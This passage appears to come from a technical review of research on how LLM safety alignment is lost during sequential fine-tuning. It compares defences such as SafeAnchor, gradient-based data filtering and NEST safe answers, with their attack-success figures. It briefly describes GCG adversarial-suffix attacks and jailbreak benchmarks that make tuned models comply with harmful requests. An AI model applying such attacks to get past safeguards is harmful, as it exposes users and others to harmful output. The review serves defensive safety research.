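A refusal rate also wouldn't explain the base score for Mistral, unless their version was much safer than the one Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested.

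These problems probably don't change the ranking, since all methods were evaluated on the same tests and the gaps between SafeAnchor and the baselines are many times the variation between runs. They do affect the claim that SafeAnchor retains 93% of the original safety. If the formula is right and only refusals changed, a 6.2-point drop in the average means an 18.6-point drop in the refusal rate. The model would then fulfill about 19 more of every 100 harmful requests, which is much less reassuring than the 93% figure. Publishing the average's three component scores would show whether this happened.

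### Attacks, conversation and harmless requests

Guo and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama models in a way that doesn't depend on the combined score. They attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful prompt, makes a model comply. SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of the attacked prompts, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad's and 31.2% for plain LoRA's. They ran the search for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so a full attack would probably succeed more often against all three.

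The SafeAnchor paper claims extra robustness because its method's lead over SafeGrad is 23.8 points under attack but 17.8 in the safety score. The comparison doesn't support that, because the attack test measures only refusals, while the safety score averages refusals with two other measures. The right baseline would be the refusal rates without an attack. On WildGuard's jailbreak prompts, SafeAnchor scored 81.3, SafeGrad 62.4 and plain LoRA 38.7.

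The paper measures conversation quality with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades from 1 to 10. SafeAnchor's model scored 6.21 and plain LoRA's 6.08, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, so the safety measures did no visible harm to ordinary conversation. But the paper doesn't give the untuned model's score, so we can't tell how much of its ability to follow instructions the model lost over the three tasks.

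None of the tests measures over-refusal. The good MT-Bench and domain scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse harmless questions about medication doses or computer security, which customers in medicine and code would ask. Safe LoRA, another weight-projection method, nearly quadrupled over-refusal on Llama-3-8B in tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

SafeAnchor might cause less over-refusal, because its stored set includes harmless requests with helpful answers and the anchor loss keeps the model close to its earlier behavior on both harmful and harmless requests. Logit matching with a similar mix left over-refusal near the base model's level. Llama-2-7B-Chat could still keep any over-refusal it started with. Running XSTest on the finished models to check this would take a few minutes.

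### Whether anyone has repeated the result

No one seems to have independently replicated SafeAnchor as of October 2026. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado study the same setting with the same adapter rank and describe SafeAnchor among related methods, but they did not run it. *Safety Anchor* (2026), published a month after SafeAnchor, is a different defense against harmful fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues have released their materials, so a replication should be easy. The most useful one would add SafeAnchor to the three-task design of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, use a newer model than Llama-2, and report separate rates for harmful and harmless requests. Comparing SafeAnchor with DER in that design would directly test whether the projection improves on matching the base model's logits.

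## Filtering high-gradient examples out of each new task

SafeAnchor and replay both need stored safety examples, which a company that has only downloaded a chat model may not have. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses only the new task's data. It leaves the loss and the adapter unchanged and skips most of the training examples, including those that would change the model most.

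Over a sequence of four tasks, filtering cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, depending on the model. But the models trained on filtered data learned little from one of the tasks, and the study doesn't measure over-refusal.

### How the filter picks examples

The gradient size of an example is the length of the gradient of its loss:

$$G_i = \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta)\|_2$$

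Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the answer in the training data, and $\theta$ the model's weights. In a model with two weights, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ has size 5. Training on an example with a larger gradient tends to change the weights more.

The filter runs on every batch throughout training, with the weights as they are at that moment:

1. It computes the loss on each example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the batch's mean. About 68% remain.
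2. It computes $G_i$ for the remaining examples and finds the median.
3. It keeps the examples closest to the median until it has 20% of the original batch.

The study uses batches of 32, and the model trains on six examples from each. In an invented batch of ten, the filter keeps two. The mean loss is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the first step keeps examples with losses between about 1.0 and 4.0.

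| Request | Loss | Gradient size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the alphabet | 0.4 | – | Dropped, loss too low |
| Write a story about a lighthouse | 1.7 | 1.2 | Dropped |
| Suggest ten picnic games | 1.5 | 1.8 | Dropped |
| Explain how tides work | 1.9 | 2.9 | Dropped |
| Summarize a paragraph | 2.0 | 3.8 | Kept (the median) |
| List three uses for vinegar | 2.1 | 4.4 | Kept |
| Pick out the dates in a letter | 2.3 | 7.5 | Dropped |
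| Is a whale a fish? | 2.5 | 12.0 | Dropped |
| Name a river in Peru | 4.6 | – | Dropped, loss too high |
| Label a review as good or bad | 6.0 | – | Dropped, loss too high |

Bach and colleagues describe their method as filtering out high-gradient examples, but in this batch it drops equal numbers of examples from the easy and hard ends.

### Which examples do the damage

The idea comes from an experiment with a single update. The team measured the gradient size of each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, on the aligned model before any tuning. They then tuned the model on either the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 random examples, or the 3,000 whose gradient sizes were closest to the median.

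The table gives the ASR on AdvBench and the VISAGE score, which is how far the ASR stays below 100%, on average, when the model's weights are shifted by small amounts in 100 random directions. A higher score means that safety survives such shifts better. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the tuned model to the pretrained model and to the aligned one; a smaller value means more similar outputs.

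| Training examples | ASR | VISAGE | KL to pretrained | KL to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 2.1 | 78.5 | – | – |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 48.8 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7 | 57.0 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8 | 65.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, untuned | 3.2 | 67.7 | – | – |
| Largest gradients | 15.1 | 48.9 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 9.8 | 52.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
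| Moderate gradients | 4.9 | 59.3 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The order is the same on both models and every measure. High-gradient examples did the most damage and left the model most like its pretrained version. Bach and colleagues link this to elasticity, the theory that a tuned model tends to revert toward its pretrained behavior because pretraining used far more data than alignment.

In their audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers in the high-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the low one. Many were labels or short factual answers, where a chat model would normally write a full sentence. Part of the shift toward the pretrained model may therefore simply be a loss of chat style. Short answers also concentrate the training on the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the safety protection. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning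 On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) independently found that the harmless examples with the largest gradients damage safety most and that over 90% of them have very short answers.

The more direct evidence for elasticity rests on small differences, and their sign looks wrong. Bach and colleagues subtracted the aligned weights from the pretrained ones to get a "reversion direction", then measured its cosine similarity with each example's gradient. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. On LLaMA, the clearest case was 0.104 against 0.102. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so by the published definitions a positive cosine means a step away from the pretrained weights. Unless the team flipped a sign without mentioning it, this result counts against their explanation.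 The filter doesn't depend on the explanation, since it uses only the size of the gradient.

### Safety over four tasks

The main experiment trains three models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2), in that order. Each task gets one epoch with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The baselines are plain tuning, a random sample of the data, O-LoRA, EWC, and a KL penalty that keeps the outputs close to the aligned model's. Each cell gives the ASR on AdvBench and then the TruthfulQA score, both averaged over the models saved after each of the four tasks and over three seeds.

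| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 36.7 / 38.2 | 44.2 / 37.8 | 16.6 / 39.7 |
| Random sample | 31.1 / 38.4 | 31.9 / 38.6 | 11.8 / 40.1 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 / 37.8 | 43.6 / 38.6 | 17.8 / 39.7 |
| EWC | 17.4 / 38.1 | 40.2 / 38.0 | 14.1 / 40.5 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 42.9 | 23.3 / 40.0 | 6.8 / 42.3 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 / 42.5 | 18.3 / 41.5 | 6.0 / 42.8 |

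The random sample is the most useful comparison because it shows how much of the safety gain comes from training on less data. On Qwen2.5, random sampling lowered the ASR by 5.6 points, and choosing by gradient lowered it by another 20.9. Filtering still left both models less safe than they were before tuning. Relative to the untuned models' ASRs of 2.1% and 3.2%, it prevented about three quarters of the rise on Qwen2.5 and a bit under two thirds on LLaMA.

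The averages also don't show how ASR changed over the sequence. On LLaMA, the filtered model's mean ASR was 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.3, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four stages. Because ASR can't be negative, at least one measurement must have been above 30% to produce that mean and standard deviation. The ASR after each task would show when that happened.

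O-LoRA did much better here than in the SafeAnchor study, where it preserved only about 5 points of a combined safety score. The models here are newer and the task sequence is different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but O-LoRA's poor result in the SafeAnchor study may not hold generally.

Commonsense reasoning scores barely changed under any method on BoolQ, ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (sentence completion) or Winogrande (pronoun puzzles). With the filter, all three models scored within 1.6 points of plain tuning on all four tests, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

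Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which shortens any training step that exceeds a set length. The best setting lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%. They conclude that the problem comes from particular examples, not the size of the steps. That is plausible, but clipping is a weak test because AdamW's rescaling undoes much of its effect.

### How strict the filter has to be

The team varied the share of each batch that the filter keeps, using Qwen3:

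| Share kept | ASR | TruthfulQA | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 43.3 | 59.3 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 58.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 43.9 | 57.1 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 42.2 | 57.2 |

Bach and colleagues write that keeping 10% of the examples improves safety but slightly lowers task performance, yet in their table this setting has both the best task score and the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

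The last row is more surprising. At 60%, the loss check cuts the batch from 32 examples to about 22, and the gradient step removes only about three more, leaving 19. Yet the ASR is almost the same as at 20%, so the loss check may account for most of the safety benefit. This would matter in practice because the per-example gradients account for most of the method's extra computation. An epoch on Dolly took 21.6 minutes with the filter and 14.4 without it. Bach and colleagues didn't test the loss check alone, and that is the first experiment I would want to see.

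They also tested a version that keeps the examples with the smallest gradients. Its ASR was lower than the standard filter's on all three models (8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%), and its TruthfulQA scores were 4 to 8 points higher, but its average task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. They recommend keeping examples with moderate gradients by default and those with small gradients where safety is critical. Many providers would probably choose small gradients, since the drop in task scores is so small.

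### Other task orders and another set of attacks

Two more runs on LLaMA changed the order of the later tasks. Each cell gives the ASR, then the average task score:

| Method | Dolly, medicine, math, reading | Dolly, reading, medicine, math |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 7.8 / 45.9 | 15.5 / 51.6 |
| EWC | 15.5 / 47.3 | 12.8 / 50.7 |
| O-LoRA | 1.2 / 48.4 | 4.0 / 49.2 |
| Moderate gradients | 1.0 / 48.7 | 0.8 / 52.3 |

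The filter did best on both measures in both orders, but its lead over O-LoRA on safety is tiny in the first. These ASRs are far below the 18.3% in the main table. An average of 1.0% over four stages would mean that no stage was above 4%, so the lower ASRs probably describe only the final model. Dolly comes first in every order. When the team replaced it with Alpaca, a similar set of general instructions, the ASR on Qwen2.5 was 39.8% after plain tuning, 19.0% with a random sample and 10.4% with the filter.

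The team ran HarmBench with both direct requests and jailbreaks. LLaMA's ASR was 27.8% after plain tuning, 31.0% with EWC, 10.0% with O-LoRA and 5.0% with the filter. The filter's advantage over plain tuning therefore extends beyond AdvBench, at least on this model.

### When the dropped examples are the useful ones

The examples a model gets most wrong usually have large gradients, and they may be the ones it most needs to learn the task. Filtering them out hurt learning on the medical questions. The table gives the change in each model's MedMCQA score during training on that task.

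| Model | Plain tuning | Random sample | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.9 | +3.1 | +0.4 |

With the filter, Qwen3 learned almost nothing from the medical data and LLaMA got slightly worse, while a random sample worked nearly as well as the full set. Answers to multiple-choice questions are short, so the filter has no long, conversational answers to select. It probably just removes the questions the model finds hardest and easiest.

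With the filter, Qwen3 also learned less math but forgot less of it. It scored 69.9% on GSM8K right after training, against 76.6% under plain tuning, but after all four tasks it scored 61.8%, against 40.4%. Its backward transfer was −4.3, compared with −18.5. Having less to forget doesn't fully explain this result, because the filtered model's final average over the three later tasks was also higher, at 58.5 against 50.6. On LLaMA, the average task score over the whole sequence was the same with and without the filter.

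Researchers disagree about which training examples to keep. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) pruned the image examples with the lowest scores for gradient or prediction error and kept the harder ones. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) likewise treats a larger gradient as a stronger training signal for language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, take an approach closer to that of Bach and colleagues, keeping examples with gradients of a typical size and dropping those with very large gradients as noisy or confusing. In their tests, training on half of the data, chosen this way, gave better results in medicine, law and finance than training on all of it. They tuned on one domain at a time, on questions with written answers, which may be why the filter did not hurt performance.

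### Size or direction

Gradient size measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights but not in which direction. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) objects that an example with a moderate gradient can still be destructive if the gradient's direction conflicts with what the model already knows.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, filter by gradient direction instead. They compared each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular instruction-tuning dataset, with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that were most similar. Training on the rest lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from 47.7% to 37% on Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% on Llama 3.2 1B, and from 48% to 41% on Olmo 2 1B. The removed examples were clearly shorter in only about half of the main subsets, so the filter does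 not just select short answers. However, it needs a collection of unsafe answers, which Bach and colleagues set out to avoid, and the team tested it on one large update, not on a sequence of tasks.

Neither kind of filter seems to be enough alone. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the SafeAnchor team) tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 100 harmless examples. A random set raised the ASR from 6.2% to 76.2%. The 100 that looked safest by gradient direction, following *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), still raised it to 52.7%, and the 100 that looked safest by gradient size and answer length raised it to 66.7%. This setting is harsher than the one Bach and colleagues used, since LoRA training on 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, although LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025),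 which scores examples by the model's internal activations, also concludes that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and suggests combining filtering with safer training methods.

### No test of harmless requests

Bach and colleagues put Dolly first because it reduces the excessive refusals of aligned models. Their filter then skips 80% of Dolly, so it may preserve the refusals that training on Dolly was meant to remove. They report no over-refusal rate, and the commonsense tests don't measure over-refusal because their questions don't sound risky.

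The results under the other task orders make this gap more important. After four tasks that did not train it to refuse, the filtered LLaMA had an ASR of about 1%, below the untuned model's 3.2%. It may have become more cautious, or it may have learned to answer in a few words, which a judge would rarely call harmful. Running XSTest and reading some of the answers would help distinguish these explanations. Reddy and colleagues did run OR-Bench on their filtered models, and the over-refusal rates usually stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

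## How the first safety training affects what survives later tuning

Most of the methods covered so far change the later updates. A provider that does its own safety training can also change where that training comes in the sequence or which answers it teaches. Two studies test such changes, but each adds only one or two later stages, so neither shows how safety losses build up over a long sequence.

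One study found that models forget more of their safety training when a capability task comes after it, and that the loss is larger for some demographic groups than for others. In another, models that learned to explain why a request is harmful were safer than models that learned stock refusals. But after tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions, even the safer models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

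### Safety training before or after a capability task

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Meta, trained models on a safety task and a capability task in both orders. It measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task caused by training on the second. Models trained on the safety task first forgot more of it than models trained on the capability task first forgot of theirs.

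In one chain, the safety task was a question-answering version of ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. The capability task was CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes/no questions about everyday facts. Accuracy on the safety task fell by 38 percentage points, to 62% or lower.

This kind of test measures whether a model recognizes toxic language, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could lose one ability and keep the other. Some of the drop may also come from a format problem like the ones in TRACE.

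Safety training is best done last. A provider can do this within its own training stages, but a customer's tuning always comes afterwards, so the provider can repeat some safety training after each customer update. Ung and colleagues found that replaying 5% of the first task's data helped the models recover, which fits the quick recoveries Zheng and colleagues got from ten refusals. The replay experiments on three tasks suggest checking for over-refusal afterwards.

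### Biased forgetting

An average can hide that a model has become much worse at protecting one group of people. Ung and colleagues call this biased forgetting. Let $F_g$ be the drop in safety accuracy on test items about group $g$, and $\bar F$ the average drop. The gap for the worst-hit group is

$$\max_g F_g - \bar F$$

Here is an invented case with three groups of equal size:

| Group | Accuracy after safety training | Accuracy after capability training | Forgetting |
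|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| B | 88 | 56 | 32 |
| C | 86 | 38 | 48 |
| Average | 88 | 52 | 36 |

The gap is 12 points (48 − 36). Before the capability training, the three groups were within 4 points of each other, so a fairness check at that stage would have found little wrong. In the ToxiGen chain, the gap was 10.1 points and the average loss was 38.

Even if a model forgets evenly across groups, the worst group will score below the average by chance. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 52% for all 13 groups. With 100 test statements per group, the gap between the worst group and the average would be about 9 points. With 1,000, it would be about 3. A 10-point gap is therefore convincing evidence of uneven forgetting only if the test sets are large or the same groups come out worst in repeated runs.

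Some safety examples appear to be consistently easier to forget than others. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual safety examples while an aligned model was tuned on other data, counting an example as forgotten if the model first answered it safely and later answered it harmfully at any check. When 10% or 20% of the new data was harmful, the model forgot about twice as many examples as it did with clean data, but many of the forgotten examples were the same. The forgotten sets also overlapped substantially when the model was tuned on movie reviews, math problems or news classification. These examples tended to be underrepresented in the safety data, and the model's loss on them rose faster when its weights changed.

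Because the overlap carries over between tasks, a provider can look for fragile examples before it knows what customers will upload. Chen and colleagues run a trial update on Alpaca instructions with some harmful examples mixed in, and put every safety example that the model forgets into a "vulnerable" group. They then repeat the safety training with a sampler that picks the group the model is currently doing worse on more often. In simplified form, the probability $q_i$ of picking group $i$ changes at each step according to

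$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\, e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta f_j}}$$

where $f_i$ is the group's loss, including its loss after a small harmful shift in the weights, and $\eta$ is a step size. If both groups start at 0.5, with losses of 0.4 and 1.4 and $\eta = 1$, the sampler next picks the weaker group 73% of the time. This lowered harmful scores on four later tasks compared with other defenses. The same procedure could use demographic groups, which would make it a direct treatment for biased forgetting, but the two studies define their groups differently and nobody seems to have combined them.

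### Learning rate and batch size

Ung and colleagues varied the learning rate but kept the batch size at 16, so their results don't show the effect of batch size. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports results for different learning rates and batch sizes. It gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully after one epoch on Alpaca. That share was 0.3% before tuning.

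| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the share of harmful responses at every batch size. Smaller batches also increased the share. This may be partly because an epoch with batches of 16 has eight times as many update steps as one with batches of 128. But the number of steps can't be the whole reason, because training the same model for longer did little to raise the share, which was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five.

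The table has no task scores, so the gentler settings might have taught the model less. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) measured both how well a model learned a new task and how well it kept earlier abilities. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tools for a request. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored only 1.0 point lower on that task than with more aggressive settings, but 9.3 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Choosing settings by the new task's score alone would have favored the aggressive ones.

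The two studies seem to disagree about small batches, but Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size and the learning rate together. At a lower learning rate, the model needs more steps to learn the task, and smaller batches provide more steps in the same number of epochs. So it makes sense to lower the learning rate first, and the batch size only if the model stops learning. It is less clear how much this protects refusals, because Joshi and colleagues' main test suite averages nine categories, and only two of them are jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful prompts.

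### Three kinds of safe answer

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same harmful prompts with different answers. They started from pretrained models rather than chat models, so they controlled all of the safety training. They first trained each model on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe answers, then on 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

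The safe answers came from three sources:

- **Stock refusals** are drawn at random from a list of fixed sentences.
- **Own refusals** are the replies that the instruction-tuned version of the same model gives to the harmful prompts.
- **NEST targets** (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) come from the same instruction-tuned model, but with an added instruction to analyze how and why the request is harmful and to respond on that basis.

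If a user asks for a forged doctor's note, a stock refusal would be "Sorry, I cannot help with that." In a NEST target, the model might instead explain that a forged note misuses a doctor's name and could get the user fired, then suggest asking the employer for unpaid leave.

The added instruction isn't enough when the model that writes the answers has strong habits. 93.9% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers still opened with a conventional refusal, and the answers averaged 36 words. Zhang and colleagues therefore weakened that habit in the Llama and Qwen teacher models before generating the answers. After this step, only 0.2% of Llama's answers opened that way, and the average length rose to 117 words. The team removed empty or malformed answers and checked samples from each category of harm. This check matters because a teacher with weakened refusals may sometimes write a harmful answer, which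 the student would then learn as a safe one.

### What "outlier" means

Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals are easy to lose because they are outliers in the model's own distribution of text. They call responses outliers if the pretrained model assigns them low probability and they are nearly the same whatever the request.

They measure the first property by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in a text. If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. They measure the second property by how much the wording of a model's replies to different prompts overlaps. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot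 provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of replies.

Under this definition, refusing does not by itself make a reply an outlier. A reply that turns down the forged note for reasons specific to forged notes would be close to ordinary text.

Two experiments support the account. In the first, models learned to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. They learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and gave the same reply to harmful prompts they hadn't seen. Learning a fixed refusal looks much like learning to repeat any other fixed string.

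The second experiment measured the size of the gradient at the model's output layer for each kind of answer. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation, and 7.3 for answers written for each prompt. This pattern resembles Bach and colleagues' finding that examples with large gradients and short answers do the most damage in later tuning. However, the test used only four prompts and covered only the start of training, so it doesn't show that behavior learned through large gradients is also easier to erase.

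### Safety before and after 10,000 harmless instructions

The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully, as judged by a language model. The last column gives the share of safe answers that remained after the later tuning. For example, the Qwen model with NEST targets answered 71.2% of the requests safely before the later tuning and 41.3% after it, so it kept 58%.

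| Model | Safe answers learned | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50 |
| | Own refusals | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68 |
| | NEST targets | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18 |
| | Own refusals | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33 |
| | NEST targets | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35 |
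| | Own refusals | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50 |
| | NEST targets | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61 |

NEST ended safest on all three models, and stock refusals did worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that natural safety answers are better retained. The comparison with stock refusals supports this. The comparison with the models' own refusals gives weaker support, because NEST kept a larger share of its initial safety only on Llama, tied on Mistral and was 10 points behind on Qwen. NEST already had much of its final lead before the later tuning.

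Perplexity predicts some of this pattern. On Qwen, the model's own refusals had slightly lower perplexity than NEST (2.4 against 2.5) and lasted better. On Mistral, the model's own refusals had a perplexity of 7.4 and NEST 2.8, yet both lasted equally well. The correlation between perplexity and the increase in harm was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model but 0.28 over all the data, and the team recommends perplexity only as a quick screening measure.

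Most of these models weren't very safe at the start, and none was safe at the end. They were pretrained networks trained on a thousand safety examples, a small fraction of what a commercial chat model receives. The results therefore compare kinds of safe answers, but are little help in estimating how much safety a well-aligned model would lose.

NEST's advantage over stock refusals also held for a different kind of later task, grade-school math. Three epochs of math training lowered the Llama model's refusal rate on AdvBench from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST. That is about a quarter of the original rate with stock refusals and half with NEST. The test didn't include own refusals, the stronger baseline.

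Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of later tuning data from 1,000 to 10,000 instructions. Harm changed little at the low end of this range, rose fastest in the middle, and then leveled off.

### Training on a longer stretch of the answer

Training a model to behave safely further into its answers should counter the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, because the model can then break off a harmful reply at more points. NEST targets do this to some extent because they are longer.

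Zhang and colleagues tested depth with two variants of each kind of answer. The "delay" variant puts one sentence of the model's natural output before the safe answer. The "deep" variant follows Qi and colleagues' method of training the model to return to a safe answer after starting a harmful one.

They report that both variants lose less safety under later tuning but are somewhat less safe overall. Their numbers only partly support this. With own refusals on Llama, harmful answers rose by 7 points in the deep variant and 31 in the basic version. But the deep model already answered 76% of requests harmfully before the later tuning, so it had little safety left to lose. Measured by the share of safe answers kept, only one of the six NEST variants beat basic NEST, by about one point. Basic NEST also ended with the lowest harmful share on every model.

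The idea may still be right. The variants put unsafe or unfiltered text before the safe answer, which Zhang and colleagues note can itself teach unsafe output. They also acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of length from those of natural wording and of fitting the answer to the request. A cleaner test would compare short and long safe answers with nothing harmful before them.

### Preference training

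Many developers finish alignment by training on preferences between pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues adapted NEST to this stage using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses from the model, scored them for helpfulness and harm, and chose one that was both safe and helpful as the preferred response. Using the model's own responses keeps the preferred text close to what the model would write anyway. They trained the comparison model on the dataset's existing pairs.

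| Model | Pairs | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Existing | 0.1 | 75.4 |
| | NEST | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | Existing | 66.3 | 86.8 |
| | NEST | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | Existing | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| | NEST | 3.5 | 45.8 |

Mistral was almost perfectly safe after preference training, but after further tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions it answered about three quarters of the requests harmfully. Vicuna was less safe than Mistral before this tuning and much safer after it. Developers usually publish safety scores measured right after alignment, but these are evidently a poor guide to how long the safety will last.

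NEST's final advantage was only 2 to 4 points. A further test on Alpaca-7B compared ways of choosing the preferred response from safe candidates. The final rate of harmful answers was 58.6% with the lowest-perplexity candidate, 60.8% with NEST's rule, 61.0% with a random choice, and 65.8% with the highest-perplexity candidate. This test is better evidence for the outlier account than the main comparison is, since all the candidates were safe and came from the same model. The absolute numbers call for caution, because NEST on Alpaca-7B starts at 13.3% in this test but at 58.1% in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

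### Over-refusal and what explanations give away

To check for over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama models on XSTest. The NEST model refused 9.6% of the harmless requests and the stock-refusal model 9.2%, a difference of one request in 250. On XSTest's unsafe requests, the NEST model refused 75.5% and the stock-refusal model 76.0%. So NEST didn't cause over-refusal, but it showed no safety advantage on this test. They ran the tests right after the safety training, so the results don't show how later tuning affected over-refusal.

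Explaining why something is dangerous can also reveal how it works. The team used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how specific and usable the harmful content in each AdvBench response was. At a threshold of 3, the NEST model had the fewest usable answers, with 20.8% against 23.5% for stock refusals. At a threshold of 4, it had 5.2%, more than stock refusals (4.0%) or own refusals (3.3%). These differences are six and ten responses out of 520. None of the responses that the judge classed as refusals contained usable detail, so the risk seems to come from requests the model fulfills.

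### How closely safety data should resemble later tasks

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggests making safe answers more like ordinary text. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a hypothesis that seems to conflict with this. It holds that safety training lasts less well when its data closely resemble the later task's data, because the model has then learned safe behavior from a narrow range of examples and overfits to them. To test this, the experimenters use the model's internal representations to compare each later example with the safety examples, then build one safety set from the closest matches and another from the most distant.

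Both ideas can be true because they concern different kinds of similarity. NEST brings the wording of safe answers closer to what the pretrained model would write, while the other hypothesis concerns how closely the safety data matches a particular later dataset. But ordinary instruction data also consists of natural, explanatory answers, so NEST targets could resemble it more closely than stock refusals do. Selecting NEST targets by their distance from the later data would show whether the two effects conflict. A provider could run that experiment only for tasks it can predict, since it must choose the safety data before customers upload theirs.

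## Vision-language models that learn a sequence of visual tasks

Developers also update vision-language models on one task after another, and a harmful request to such a model can be in the image, in the text, or only in the combination of the two. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) tuned a safety-aligned vision-language model on six visual tasks in a row. Plain sequential tuning raised its average attack success rate (ASR) from 2.9% to 42.6%. With their method, Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA), which restores some weights to their old values after each task, the final ASR was 4.8%.

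The safety result looks solid for this one model. But a simpler version of HPA provides nearly all of the benefit, and the study doesn't measure over-refusal, which the safety data used to align the model is known to cause.

### Adding images already costs safety

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to a chat model through a small connecting module. Training the combined model normally changes the chat model's weights too, so building a vision-language model is itself an update that can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

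Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B with Vicuna-7B, the chat model it was built from, using only text prompts. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, while LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5%. Harmful text in LLaVA's training data caused part of the increase, but a version retrained without the examples that a classifier flagged still failed to refuse 22.5%.

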